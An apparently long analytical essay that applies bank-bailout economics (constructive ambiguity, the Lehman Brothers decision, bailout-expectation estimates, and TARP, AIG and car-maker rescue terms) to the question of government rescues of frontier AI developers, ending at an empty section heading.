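Private lenders also make good use of vagueness. Goodfriend and Lacker describe a common clause in credit agreements that lets a bank stop lending after a "materially adverse change" in the borrower's finances, without defining such a change. The bank's own money is at stake, so a borrower in trouble can expect it to use the clause and has reason to be careful. A central bank passes its losses on to taxpayers and is under pressure to lend, so a large bank can read the same vague wording as a sign that help is likely. Goodfriend and Lacker therefore prefer that a central bank build a reputation for restraint,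 despite the drawbacks.

Stern adds that ambiguity causes avoidable losses if the officials in charge oppose rescues. Creditors who don't know this will lend to risky banks at too low a rate, and will learn better only by losing money. A clear statement of policy, backed by measures that make it believable, might have prevented some of those losses. Stern concedes that ambiguity imposes more discipline than an open guarantee, at least at first, but he expects this "honeymoon period" to end, or at least shrink a great deal, after the first rescue. Together, these points imply that ambiguity helps only an authority that is more inclined to rescue firms than they believe, and only until they find out.

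### Uncertainty in a panic

Bagehot objected that vagueness makes panics worse. If depositors don't know whether the central bank will lend to their bank, it is safer for them to withdraw their money. Dmitri Vinogradov revived this concern in a 2012 paper on the "destructive effects" of constructive ambiguity in risky times. Regulators evidently shared it in 1984, when they responded to the run on Continental with an open guarantee.

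Matsuoka and Watanabe reach a different result in a model where panics happen because banks run short of cash. A lender of last resort makes people better off overall, but it also leads banks to hold less cash, so panics become more frequent. Constructive ambiguity leads banks to hold more cash, which reduces both panics and risky investment. But it also lowers welfare, and Matsuoka and Watanabe suggest that a central bank would therefore be tempted to abandon the policy.

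The two views are compatible, because banks set their cash holdings before a panic and depositors decide whether to run during one. An authority would ideally be vague beforehand and clear once trouble starts. But banks that foresee this change have no reason to worry about the earlier vagueness.

### The case for saying more

Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued in 2003 that a clear promise of rescue can make banks more careful than ambiguity does, if the promise covers only shocks outside their control. As Eijffinger and Nijskens summarise the argument, the promise makes a bank's future more valuable, and the bank's wish to protect that future outweighs the moral hazard.

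To see how in the worked example, suppose that the 100 the owners stand to lose is the value of the firm's future profits, and that an outside shock has a 30 percent chance of wiping those profits out whatever the firm does. The owners then expect future profits of only 70. Halving a 10 percent chance of an accident saves them 3.5, less than the 4 it costs, so they don't make the effort. If the state promises full protection against the outside shock and none against an accident, expected future profits return to 100. Halving the accident risk now saves the owners 5, so they make the effort.

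A promise of this kind needs a workable test of what was outside the firm's control, because a bank that borrowed heavily before a recession, for example, will blame the recession for its losses. The state must also keep its promise to refuse support after an accident that was within the firm's control, when time inconsistency again gives it a reason to step in.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes a broader case for openness in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (2015). He argues that unelected officials who put public money at risk should publish the principles that guide them. He would forbid central banks to lend knowingly to an insolvent firm that no realistic recovery could save. The public should know broadly how the central bank judges solvency and values collateral, and should be able to examine its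 decisions afterwards. Legislators would decide how confident the central bank must be of a firm's solvency before it lends. They would also provide an orderly way to close bankrupt banks, so that the central bank's refusals to lend are credible.

Tucker accepts much of Corrigan's point about cookbooks. He doubts that authorities can credibly say they will never undertake certain operations, and he expects any set of instructions to fail to cover some crisis. He would therefore settle in advance who decides what to do in such cases. The Bank of England, for example, needs the Chancellor's permission to go beyond its published framework, which gives it a reason to make that framework as complete as possible. This seems a better way to prepare for unforeseeable crises than silence, since authorities can disclose their principles and still be free to act. But Tucker acknowledges that central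 banks give emergency help so rarely that outsiders struggle to tell whether they are following their stated policy.

### Ambiguity with a handful of AI developers

That difficulty would be much worse for frontier AI developers. A rule of refusing support in two out of three failures means little if only one large developer fails in a decade. Tax authorities publish the share of returns they audit, and Goodfriend and Lacker think this figure may influence taxpayers far more than any single audit. No government could publish a comparable refusal rate for so few companies, so people would have to judge the whole policy from each decision.

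Suppose a developer's owners think it 90 percent likely that the government would decide by lottery, with a one in five chance of rescue, and 10 percent likely that it would always rescue. Their *q* is 28 percent, which is low enough to keep them careful if cover is 60 percent. Then the government rescues a competitor. A government that always rescues is five times as likely to do this as one that uses the lottery, so the owners now think it 36 percent likely that they face a government that always rescues, and their *q* rises to 49 percent. They stop being careful, even if the government did decide by lottery. A refusal would have lowered their *q* to 20 percent. With thousands of banks, later cases could correct a misleading first one, but there may be too few developers for that to happen.

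Outsiders might not even agree on what counted as a rescue, because state support need not be money. A government that gave a struggling developer a large contract could say that it needed the service, and outsiders could not easily disprove this. Owners of other developers would decide for themselves whether the contract was a rescue.

The largest developers are also the least likely to doubt that they would be rescued. In Freixas's model, rescue becomes certain once a failure is costly enough, and he treats it as well known that constructive ambiguity does not apply to very large banks. Few people would expect a government to save a small AI company. Many banks fall between these extremes, but frontier AI may have hardly any such firms. If rivals could absorb a failed leader, as Leicht thinks, a government can easily refuse to help, and if they could not, the leader's owners have little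 reason to think that help is uncertain.

Officials may well not know which is true. Santos and Suarez suggest that this uncertainty would reassure the owners of a developer that looked important, because an authority that can't rule out serious damage will tend to help. A government could weaken the owners' expectation of help by finding out beforehand whether other companies could take over the developer's data centres, staff and public contracts. This would lower *q* for a developer that proved replaceable but raise it for one that did not.

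Sacks's flat refusal was unambiguous, but owners who doubt it still have to guess whether the state would help them. Cordella and Levy Yeyati's argument suggests a more selective approach. A government might offer help after a shock that no developer could have prevented, such as a blockade that cut off the supply of chips, while making clear that owners would lose everything after an accident caused by their own model. Vagueness is hardest to justify for accidents, because owners' expectations about them affect safety effort the most.

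## The Lehman Brothers decision and the evidence on whether refusals are believed

The best evidence on whether creditors believe a refusal comes from September 2008, when American officials let Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, go bankrupt. They had rescued other firms earlier that year and rescued another the next day.

### From Bear Stearns to the rescue law

Before the crisis, lenders treated the largest financial firms as almost riskless. According to *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), giant banks paid only about 0.1 percentage points of extra interest on one-year funding, despite owing enormous sums. *From the “Lender of Last Resort” to “Too Big to Fail”* (Lacker, 2024), by a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces this confidence to a practice that began in the mid-1960s. The Fed would lend to a failing bank long enough for uninsured creditors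 to get out before it closed, and each case widened the group of lenders who expected protection.

Bear Stearns, another investment bank, ran out of cash in March 2008. The Fed gave it an emergency loan on 14 March and then put up about $29 billion against its hard-to-sell assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy it. Shareholders lost most of their money, but lenders lost none. Investment banks normally had no access to Fed loans, so creditors learned that protection now extended beyond ordinary banks.

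On 7 September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, and the Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion. Shareholders again lost nearly everything. Bondholders kept their claims in full, although the government had never legally guaranteed the bonds.

Lehman's lenders withdrew their funding the following week. By Friday 12 September Lehman had almost no cash, and officials spent the weekend trying to sell it. Barclays nearly bought it, but British regulators insisted on a shareholder vote that would have taken a month or two to organise. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning. Even then the refusal of support was incomplete, because the Fed lent between $20 billion and $28 billion to Lehman's New York trading subsidiary to keep it open until Thursday.

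On Tuesday 16 September the Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer, in return for most of its shares. Creditors who had concluded on Monday that the rescues were over had to reconsider. On 3 October Congress passed a law providing $700 billion for the whole financial system, four days after the House of Representatives rejected a first version.

Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, sees a precedent for the Lehman decision in 1866, when the Bank refused to help Overend and then lent freely to everybody else (*Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, 2020). In both panics, a lender could have lost money on the one firm the authorities refused and still been right to expect help for the rest.

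### Why did officials refuse?

Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve at the time, has said repeatedly that he wanted to save Lehman and had no lawful way to do it. The law let the Fed lend to firms other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided it had satisfactory security for the loan. The Fed's lawyers took this to mean that the Fed had to be fairly confident of repayment. Bernanke says that the assets Lehman could pledge as collateral were worth much less than the loan it needed.

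Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent four years checking this explanation and rejects it. He argues that Lehman had enough collateral and that officials refused to lend for other reasons. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) summarises the study, which he published as a book in 2018.

Ball bases part of his case on what officials discussed at the time. The Fed's staff had been studying Lehman's funding since March, yet he reports in his book that there was almost no discussion of collateral or legal authority before the bankruptcy. Bernanke mentioned neither in his first public account, on 23 September. He told Congress that the authorities had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had been given time to protect themselves. He first gave the collateral explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted the earlier testimony because it suggested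 that a rescue had been possible. A commission of inquiry asked him in 2010 how large the collateral shortfall had been in dollars, and he did not answer.

Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other institutions thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Ball puts assets and liabilities at about $570 billion each and considers the worst possible run, in which Lehman can sell nothing and must immediately repay everything except its $115 billion of long-term debt. It would then have had to borrow $455 billion against assets of $570 billion. He thinks that in practice about $88 billion would have kept it open for weeks or months. The Fed already had a lending programme for investment banks, and Lehman held at least $131 billion of assets that the programme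 accepted.

The Fed did not let Lehman's London subsidiary use that programme, but from 21 September it let those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. It also accepted collateral from AIG, including shares in privately held insurance companies, which were much harder to value.

Ball concludes that Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, was the main decision-maker, although he had no legal power over the Fed's loans. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he ruled out help for Lehman, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball also thinks Paulson and the Fed underestimated the damage that would follow.

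Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that officials could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. On the legal point, Ball replies that the law in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent. Tucker objects to lending to insolvent firms because short-term lenders are repaid in full while long-term lenders are left with claims on a smaller pool of assets.

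Ball's own figures show how this could happen. The $115 billion that would have protected the Fed in his worst case was money Lehman owed its long-term lenders. If Lehman was insolvent, the Fed could have got its money back and left those lenders with a larger loss. A loan that was safe for the Fed could therefore still have shifted losses from one group of creditors to another, which Tucker thinks only elected politicians should do.

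I find Ball more convincing about officials' motives than about what a loan would have achieved. If officials believed that a lack of collateral prevented a loan, it is hard to explain why they left almost no evidence that they had measured it. But Ball accepts that nobody can know whether Lehman would have survived, and its net worth was so close to zero that small changes in the value of its property would determine whether it was solvent.

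Neither explanation amounts to a policy of refusing rescues. If the law prevented a rescue, other firms could expect help as long as they kept enough collateral. If Paulson refused because he was tired of criticism, a firm's chances depended on how many others he had recently rescued. Officials who insist that they would have saved Lehman if they could also give creditors a reason to expect a rescue next time.

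### What lenders believed afterwards

Lenders' expectations show up in the interest they charge. When a bank becomes insolvent, they lose money only if the state does not protect them, so:

expected loss in an insolvency = (1 − *q*) × loss without a rescue

Here *q* is the chance that the creditors are rescued, whatever happens to the owners. It can't be inferred from interest rates alone, because lenders also charge more when they think insolvency is more likely. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, separated the chance of rescue from the chance of insolvency by fitting a model of a bank's value to its accounts and to the prices of its debt, shares and share options. They applied the model to six of the largest American banks, using data from 2001 to 2022.

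Before the crisis, the prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the state would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). The chance of a rescue, *q*, still averaged about 87 percent, yet Berndt and colleagues find that these banks' borrowing costs rose by roughly 170 percent for a given risk of insolvency. The two figures are consistent, because a fall in *q* from 95 to 87 percent raises the chance of no rescue from 5 to 13 percent and so multiplies the lenders' expected loss by 2.6.

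Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, uses a different model. If lenders charge more while default becomes less likely, the model lowers its estimate of the probability they assign to a rescue. That estimate starts at about 94 percent, drops around Lehman's collapse, and falls again, to 75 percent, as the Dodd-Frank Act is announced and passed. It stays there until 2013 and then climbs slowly to around 85 percent.

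An earlier version of the work by Berndt and her colleagues gave very different levels, which Duffie reported in 2020.

| Estimate | Chance of rescue before the crisis | Chance of rescue afterwards | Chance of no rescue multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffie, 2020 | 65% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Berndt and colleagues, 2025 | 95% | 87% | 2.6 |
| Falasconi, 2010 to 2013 | 94% | 75% | 4.2 |
| Falasconi, later years | 94% | 85% | 2.5 |

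The levels differ widely, but apart from the years just after Dodd-Frank the last column hardly changes. This is probably because lenders' expected loss can be estimated from prices much more reliably than its two components, the chance of rescue and the loss without one. So there is fairly good evidence that lenders became less sure of rescue, but poor evidence on how sure they remain. This makes it hard to tell whether *q* is now low enough. In the first worked example, with cover at 60 percent, owners took care only if *q* was one third or less. If owners shared the lenders' expectations, *q* would meet that condition on the 2020 figure but be far too high on the 2025 one.

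Lenders might also have charged more because they thought the banks had become riskier. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, answers that the banks' capital has more than tripled since before the crisis, from $297 billion to $997 billion. The Forum has an interest in showing that "too big to fail" is over, but its point about capital is sound. *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, however, argues that the new procedures for failing banks still have important gaps, including uncertainty about who would provide the funding and whether politicians would allow the procedures to be used.

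None of these estimates isolates the effect of Lehman. New laws followed within two years, and according to Falasconi, the probability fell further when they arrived. The data from Berndt and colleagues end just before the bank failures of 2023, when, as Lacker notes, the Fed helped rescue uninsured creditors.

### Protection for the sector as a whole

Option prices suggest that refusing one rescue may leave one kind of state support in place. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it works as insurance against a crash. In 2008, an investor could buy this insurance on each bank's shares separately or on an index of the whole financial sector.

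Suppose two banks' shares trade at 100, and a put option on each bank, or on an index that averages them, insures against any fall below 50. If one bank drops to 20 and the other stays at 100, the put on the first pays 30, but the index is at 60 and its put pays nothing. If both drop to 20, every put pays 30. Separate insurance is therefore worth more than index insurance mainly when banks fail alone, so the price gap should narrow in a crisis, when banks tend to fall together.

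Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, found that the gap between the price of insuring bank shares individually and the price of insuring the sector's index widened during the financial crisis. For insurance against very large falls, the gap rose from 0.8 cents per dollar insured before the crisis to 3.8 cents during it, and peaked at 12.5 cents, or 70 percent of the price of the index put. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to a collective guarantee. In their account, investors expected the state to stop the sector from collapsing, which made index insurance cheap, but did not trust it to save any particular bank.

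This is close to what Acharya and Yorulmazer's model predicts, in which the regulator can let one bank fail but not many. It also concerns shareholders, who keep little in most rescues. A floor under the value of the sector's shares protects shareholders as a group, even if one firm's shareholders lose everything. In a 2011 version of the paper, Kelly and colleagues estimated that the guarantee accounted for as much as half of the financial sector's value during the crisis. That estimate depends heavily on their model of disasters, so the price gap itself is better evidence.

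### Do changed expectations change conduct?

Refusing a rescue can raise borrowing costs without making anyone more careful. Falasconi estimates that large American banks' leverage, the share of their funding that they borrow, fell by about 3 percentage points after 2010, and attributes about half of the fall to weaker expectations of rescue. But regulators were also forcing these banks to borrow less, and the estimated split between the two causes depends entirely on Falasconi's model.

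Germany offers a cleaner test because its savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit, for reasons that had little to do with how any one of them had been lending. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) uses records from 1996 to 2006 that match each bank to its borrowers. The banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. In the paper's 2012 version, the average borrower's Z-score, an accounting measure that is higher for safer firms, rose by 7.7 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. An earlier draft found that the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest. German banks that had never had the guarantee did not change their lending in these ways.

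Removing a guarantee can also increase risk-taking if, as Cordella and Levy Yeyati argue, the guarantee gave the bank more to lose by failing. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reports that this effect prevailed at the German savings banks, which took more risk after their funding costs rose and their expected profits fell. The higher funding costs spread from the Landesbanken, larger regional state banks that had also lost their guarantees, and were not caused by lenders watching the savings banks more closely. I am more inclined to believe Gropp and colleagues because of their detailed borrower records and comparison group, but the dispute still matters for AI. A developer that loses the prospect of support may also lose cheap funding, and Trout's point about financial distress suggests that it could then spend less on safety.

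Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied rescues of German banks between 1995 and 2006. Because risky banks need more rescues anyway, they did not rely on a simple comparison of rescued banks with others. They used regional politics, which helped to predict rescues but, they argue, had no direct effect on how much risk a bank took. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue, a large difference between banks, raised the probability of serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The assumption about politics is the study's weak point, because local politicians sit on the boards of German savings banks and may influence their lending directly.

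Both studies mostly concern small banks making ordinary loans, and neither examines a refusal. The savings banks lost a legal guarantee on a fixed timetable. Hainz notes that the Landesbanken, whose guarantees ended in the same way, could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005. The German evidence suggests that firms change their behaviour when they believe that support has gone. Officials who turn down one firm during a panic give other firms much less reason to believe that support has gone.

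### After the first refusal

Lehman's failure gave creditors some reason to believe that a government would refuse a rescue, but it also caused enormous bankruptcy costs and contagion. Duffie argues that these were unavoidable because nobody had yet developed a safe way to wind up such a firm.

If Ball is right that officials underestimated the damage, the refusal rested on a mistake they are unlikely to repeat. In the terms of the earlier example, an official who thinks that a collapse will cost 15 and a rescue 20 refuses the rescue. If the collapse then costs 50, the next official and the next firm's creditors know it. This may be why Falasconi's rescue probability has drifted back up since 2013. It might have risen further without the new procedures for closing large banks, though in 2020 Duffie still doubted that governments would have the resolve to use those procedures.

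The first refusal to rescue an AI developer would likewise show how much damage a collapse does. If rivals took over its data centres and staff within months, as Leicht expects, officials would find it easier to refuse again, and other developers would have good reason to expect them to. If the failure badly damaged lenders and chip suppliers, the second developer to fail could be more confident of a rescue than the first.

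## Penalty terms: what the 2008–2009 bank and car-maker rescues demanded

A government that doubts it could refuse to rescue a company can still decide how much the owners and managers keep. In 2008 and 2009 the US government rescued hundreds of banks, an insurer and two car makers on very different terms.

Some of those terms punished past conduct. Dilution shrinks the old owners' share of the firm by issuing new shares to the state, clawback takes back pay already awarded, and dismissal removes managers from their jobs. Other terms directed what the firm did next, such as how much it lent, which businesses it closed or how it paid its executives. Such directions can make a rescued firm safer, but they deter risk-taking before a rescue only if the people who choose the risks would hate being subject to them. Punishment can also deter those people if they expect it when they choose. Nobody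 had announced the 2008 terms in advance, so they could deter only later owners and managers.

In the first worked example, owners who are certain of a rescue make the safety effort only if their cover is below 20 percent. Cover starts at 60 percent, meaning that a rescue preserves 60 of the 100 that the owners would otherwise lose. To bring cover below 20 percent, the state must take more than two thirds of the shares. Milder terms are enough when the safety effort reduces risk more. In the second example, effort cuts the chance of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent, so cover only has to fall below 50 percent, which requires the state to take just over one sixth of the shares.

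### Mild terms for 707 banks

The Capital Purchase Program was the largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created in October 2008. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam, 2021) reports that it put $204.9 billion into 707 banks. In return, the Treasury usually received preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. The dividend was 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. Listed banks also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. These covered shares worth 15 percent of the Treasury's investment. Banks needed permission to raise their ordinary dividends. They did not have to lend the money, although Paulson later called lending the "whole purpose" of the program.

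These terms cost the owners little. Suppose a bank whose shares are worth 50 takes 10 from the Treasury. The warrants cover shares worth 1.5, or 3 percent of the bank. Even if the Treasury had received those shares free, the owners' cover would have fallen only from 60 to about 58 percent. A few weeks earlier, Warren Buffett's company had charged Goldman Sachs 10 percent on a similar investment, with warrants over shares worth as much as the investment itself. The Treasury eventually got back $226.8 billion and taxpayers made a profit, but the banks paid far less than a private investor was charging.

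The Treasury kept the terms mild because it wanted banks to accept them. On 13 October 2008 Paulson called in the heads of nine of the largest banks and asked them to take capital "for the good of the country". All nine agreed in less than four hours. Paulson later said that, if necessary, he would have told them they had no choice. Officials feared that if only weak banks took the money, accepting it would mark a bank as weak and frighten its lenders. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, a study of rescue loans in the Great Depression, notes that this stigma can spread from the banks to the rescue programme. Giving every bank the same terms avoided the problem, but it also meant that a reckless bank paid no more than a careful one.

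### Pay limits and the rush to leave

The first pay rules were narrow as well. They covered a bank's five highest-paid executives, who had to return bonuses based on inaccurate accounts and could not collect very large severance payments. Then it emerged that Merrill Lynch had paid $3.6 billion in bonuses for 2008, despite losing more than $15 billion in the last quarter. On 4 February 2009 the Treasury announced a $500,000 cap on senior executives' annual pay, which a bank could avoid through full disclosure and a shareholder vote. The Treasury also extended the rule on returning bonuses to the next twenty employees. Two weeks later Congress limited bonuses to a third of total pay and ordered a review of bonuses that rescued firms had already paid.

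The same law that made the programme much less attractive to banks also let them repay the Treasury as soon as their regulators agreed. The original terms had generally made them wait three years. Nine of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, repaid in June 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. Regulators thought other banks were too weak to follow, and in November they required those banks to raise $1 of new share capital for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC objected, and regulators relaxed the rule within weeks. TARP's inspector general, quoted by HousingWire, blamed this partly on pressure from banks that wanted to escape the pay limits and the stigma of TARP.

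The statistical evidence also suggests that pay mattered. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early, in 2009. So were larger listed banks with stronger capital and fewer bad loans. Large, healthy banks also tend to pay well, so it is hard to tell how much pay drove the early exits. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) found that strong banks tended to stay out, and that concern about executive pay led banks to refuse the money as well as to return it.

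These refusals may not have done any harm. A study that Boston College publicised found that banks that turned the money down later lent as much as those that took it, and were as well capitalised. The pay limits may simply have kept out banks that did not need help. Executives had some reason to worry about accepting the money, because turnover among them was higher at the banks that did.

Clawback achieved much less. The Treasury appointed a "Special Master", Kenneth Feinberg, to set top employees' pay at the seven firms that had received exceptional help, including AIG, Citigroup and General Motors. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) reports that total pay for the 25 best-paid people at each firm fell by an average of 54.8 percent between 2008 and 2009. Feinberg also reviewed earlier payments and called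 $1.7 billion of them "disfavored", but he decided that none was contrary to the public interest, the test Congress had set, and did not try to recover any. The government therefore cut the pay of those running the firms after the crisis but left their predecessors' pre-crisis earnings alone. An executive who expects the same treatment next time has little reason to turn down a bonus for risky business.

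### A threat to managers' control

If a bank missed six quarterly payments to the Treasury, the Treasury could appoint two directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) uses this threshold to test whether managers minded having government-appointed directors. Among banks that had missed one, two or three payments, the number of missed payments rose by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 in the next quarter, so they usually missed another. Among banks that had missed five, it rose by only 0.42. After the sixth missed payment, when the threat could no longer deter a bank, the average increase returned to 0.77. No other restriction began at the sixth missed payment, so the smaller increase just before it is good evidence that managers worked to keep government directors out.

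The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks where it became entitled to do so. Mücke and colleagues matched those 16 with similar banks in the programme and found that profits rose, the share of bad loans fell and chief executives' pay dropped at the banks that got directors. The sample is small, and the Treasury chose the banks mostly for their size. The evidence on the threat of appointment is stronger, but it concerns whether banks paid dividends they owed. It does not show that fear of a government director in 2010 would have led a bank to make safer loans in 2006.

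Bank managers seem to have feared for their jobs. In October 2012 Citigroup's board, which had gained several independent directors when the state converted its investment in 2009, forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Straight afterwards, the number of banks with six or more missed payments began to fall. These banks repaid the Treasury and left the programme at a faster rate than before, but banks that had missed fewer payments showed no such increase.

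### Safer ratios and riskier loans

Capital from the state makes a bank look safer because it gives the bank more money to absorb losses. To test whether aided banks were safer, Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared banks whose applications for aid the government approved with financially similar banks that it rejected. Approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they shifted towards riskier borrowers. In an earlier version of the study, their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with that of the rejected banks.

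Capital ratios did not show regulators the banks' shift to riskier borrowers, because these ratios treat most loans of one type alike. A bank with capital of 8 against mortgages of 100 has a ratio of 8 percent. If the state adds 3 of capital, the ratio rises to 11 percent, and it stays there if the bank then replaces its careful borrowers with reckless ones. Slides for the early version, *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, report the net effect on the banks' beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. Beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, although the banks had reduced their borrowing.

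Duchin and Sosyura left out the largest banks. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covers 1980 to 2014 and also finds that rescued banks took more risk. Neither result shows that conditions can't work, because the programme set no condition on how risky new loans could be.

### AIG and the legality of dilution

The Federal Reserve's terms for AIG were far harsher. In return for its loan, the government took 79.9 percent of the company, leaving the old shareholders with 20.1 percent of whatever value the rescue preserved. Even if the rescue had preserved all of it, their cover would have been just above the 20 percent limit in the worked example. AIG's shares never came close to their old value, so the real cover was much lower.

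AIG's employees fared better than its shareholders, who lost almost everything. DeVaro and Fung (2011) cite reports that AIG, after losing $61.7 billion in a single quarter, paid out $450 million in executive bonuses and other payments that its contracts required. The rescue had kept AIG out of bankruptcy, so it was still bound by its promises to staff.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive, sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve could legally lend to AIG but could not take shares in return. The court awarded no damages, however, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Starr International Co. v. United States*. Starr had wanted at least the $18.3 billion the government made by selling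 the shares, Financial Advisor reported. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling on the shares without deciding whether it was right. The appeals judges held that any such claim belonged to AIG itself, not to its shareholders, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018.

The courts have therefore never settled whether the Federal Reserve may take shares as a condition of an emergency loan. A government that wants owners to fear dilution should first write this power into law, because owners who think they could win their shares back in court will discount the threat. The 2015 ruling on damages should still discourage lawsuits from owners whose company had no other way to survive.

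### The car makers

General Motors and Chrysler got the harshest treatment, and theirs was the only large rescue in which lenders bore a substantial share of the losses. In December 2008 the Bush administration lent them $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund, on condition that they produce plans for becoming viable. The Obama administration made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign, then rejected both plans on 30 March 2009. It gave Chrysler 30 days to agree a partnership with Fiat and GM 60 days to find deeper cuts. Chrysler entered bankruptcy on 30 April and GM on 1 June.

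The old shareholders of GM and Chrysler lost their entire investment. Holders of about $27 billion of GM's bonds received a tenth of the new company and some warrants, while the American government took about 61 percent. Chrysler's secured lenders recovered about 29 cents on the dollar. The rescuers of Continental, Bear Stearns and AIG had protected the lenders, but after 2009 lenders to car makers could no longer count on such protection.

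The government could also enforce its steering terms, because both car makers needed more money within weeks and the government had not yet promised it. The banks had received their capital in one payment, and once a firm has the whole sum, the state can punish a breach only by harming a company it has just rescued.

In a 2015 retrospective, Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, economists who had served in the Obama administration, concluded that the car-maker rescue had gone better than most people predicted. GM and Chrysler were profitable again, and the government had recovered about $9 billion less than the roughly $80 billion it put in. Their study is a history of the decision and the industry's recovery, with no comparison group, so it can't establish what would have happened without the rescue. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that the intervention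 distorted the bankruptcy process and that ordinary proceedings might have saved both companies, perhaps with less intrusive help. The usual answer is that nobody was willing to finance bankruptcies of that size in early 2009, which seems right for GM. Chrysler was a closer call, and Goolsbee himself had opposed saving it because he thought most of its customers would switch to GM and Ford. Leicht makes much the same argument as Goolsbee about a failed AI developer.

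### Royal Bank of Scotland and the European Commission

In the European Union, which then included Britain, a government needs the European Commission's approval before it rescues a firm. The Commission normally asks for a credible restructuring plan, a contribution from the owners and measures to protect competitors. Royal Bank of Scotland took £45.5 billion from the British state, which ended up owning more than 80 percent of the bank. Its chief executive, Fred Goodwin, lost his job and, after a public outcry, gave up roughly half of his pension of about £700,000 a year.

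In December 2009 the Commission approved the aid on condition that the bank sell its insurance business, its card-payments business and more than 300 branches. The bank sold the first two. It spent years trying to sell the branches, and a sale to Santander collapsed in 2012. In 2017 the Commission instead accepted a package worth about £835 million to help rival banks win small-business customers. By then, nobody had much to gain from forcing through a sale that had already cost the bank a large sum. An outside enforcer is less exposed to domestic pressure than a finance ministry, but the Commission still had to choose between enforcing a condition and keeping a rescued bank healthy.

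### Harsh terms and late requests

Tough rescue terms make owners more careful beforehand but less willing to ask for help when they need it. Suppose the owners of a troubled firm can either ask for a rescue now or gamble on a recovery. The gamble has a 30 percent chance of leaving them with 60 of their original 100 and otherwise leaves them with nothing, so it is worth 18 on average. If a rescue would leave them with only 10, they will gamble. The public then faces a 70 percent chance of a collapse that costs 50, or 35 on average, when a prompt rescue would have cost 20.

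Here, if the state leaves the owners with between 18 and 20, they have reason to ask for help and safety effort is still worthwhile. This range is narrow, and it disappears if the gamble's chance of success is 40 percent, because the gamble is then worth 24. In that case the state would have to step in without waiting for a request. Bank supervisors can sometimes do this because they inspect banks' books continuously. Paulson's meeting with the nine banks was a cruder way of stepping in unasked.

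AI developers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor to notice when they are in financial trouble. A major accident would almost certainly be noticed, but the small failures that come before it might not be. Founders who expect to lose their company after any serious incident have a reason not to disclose early warning signs.

Political pressure may keep officials from choosing the right degree of harshness. Congress tightened the pay rules because voters were furious about bonuses, and regulators loosened the exit rules because large banks complained. Similar anger is already building over AI. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry and blame the Obama administration's troubles on the perception that it had rescued bankers and held nobody accountable. Such anger can make a threat of punishment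 more believable, but it gives owners little idea of which terms they would face.

### The same terms at an AI developer

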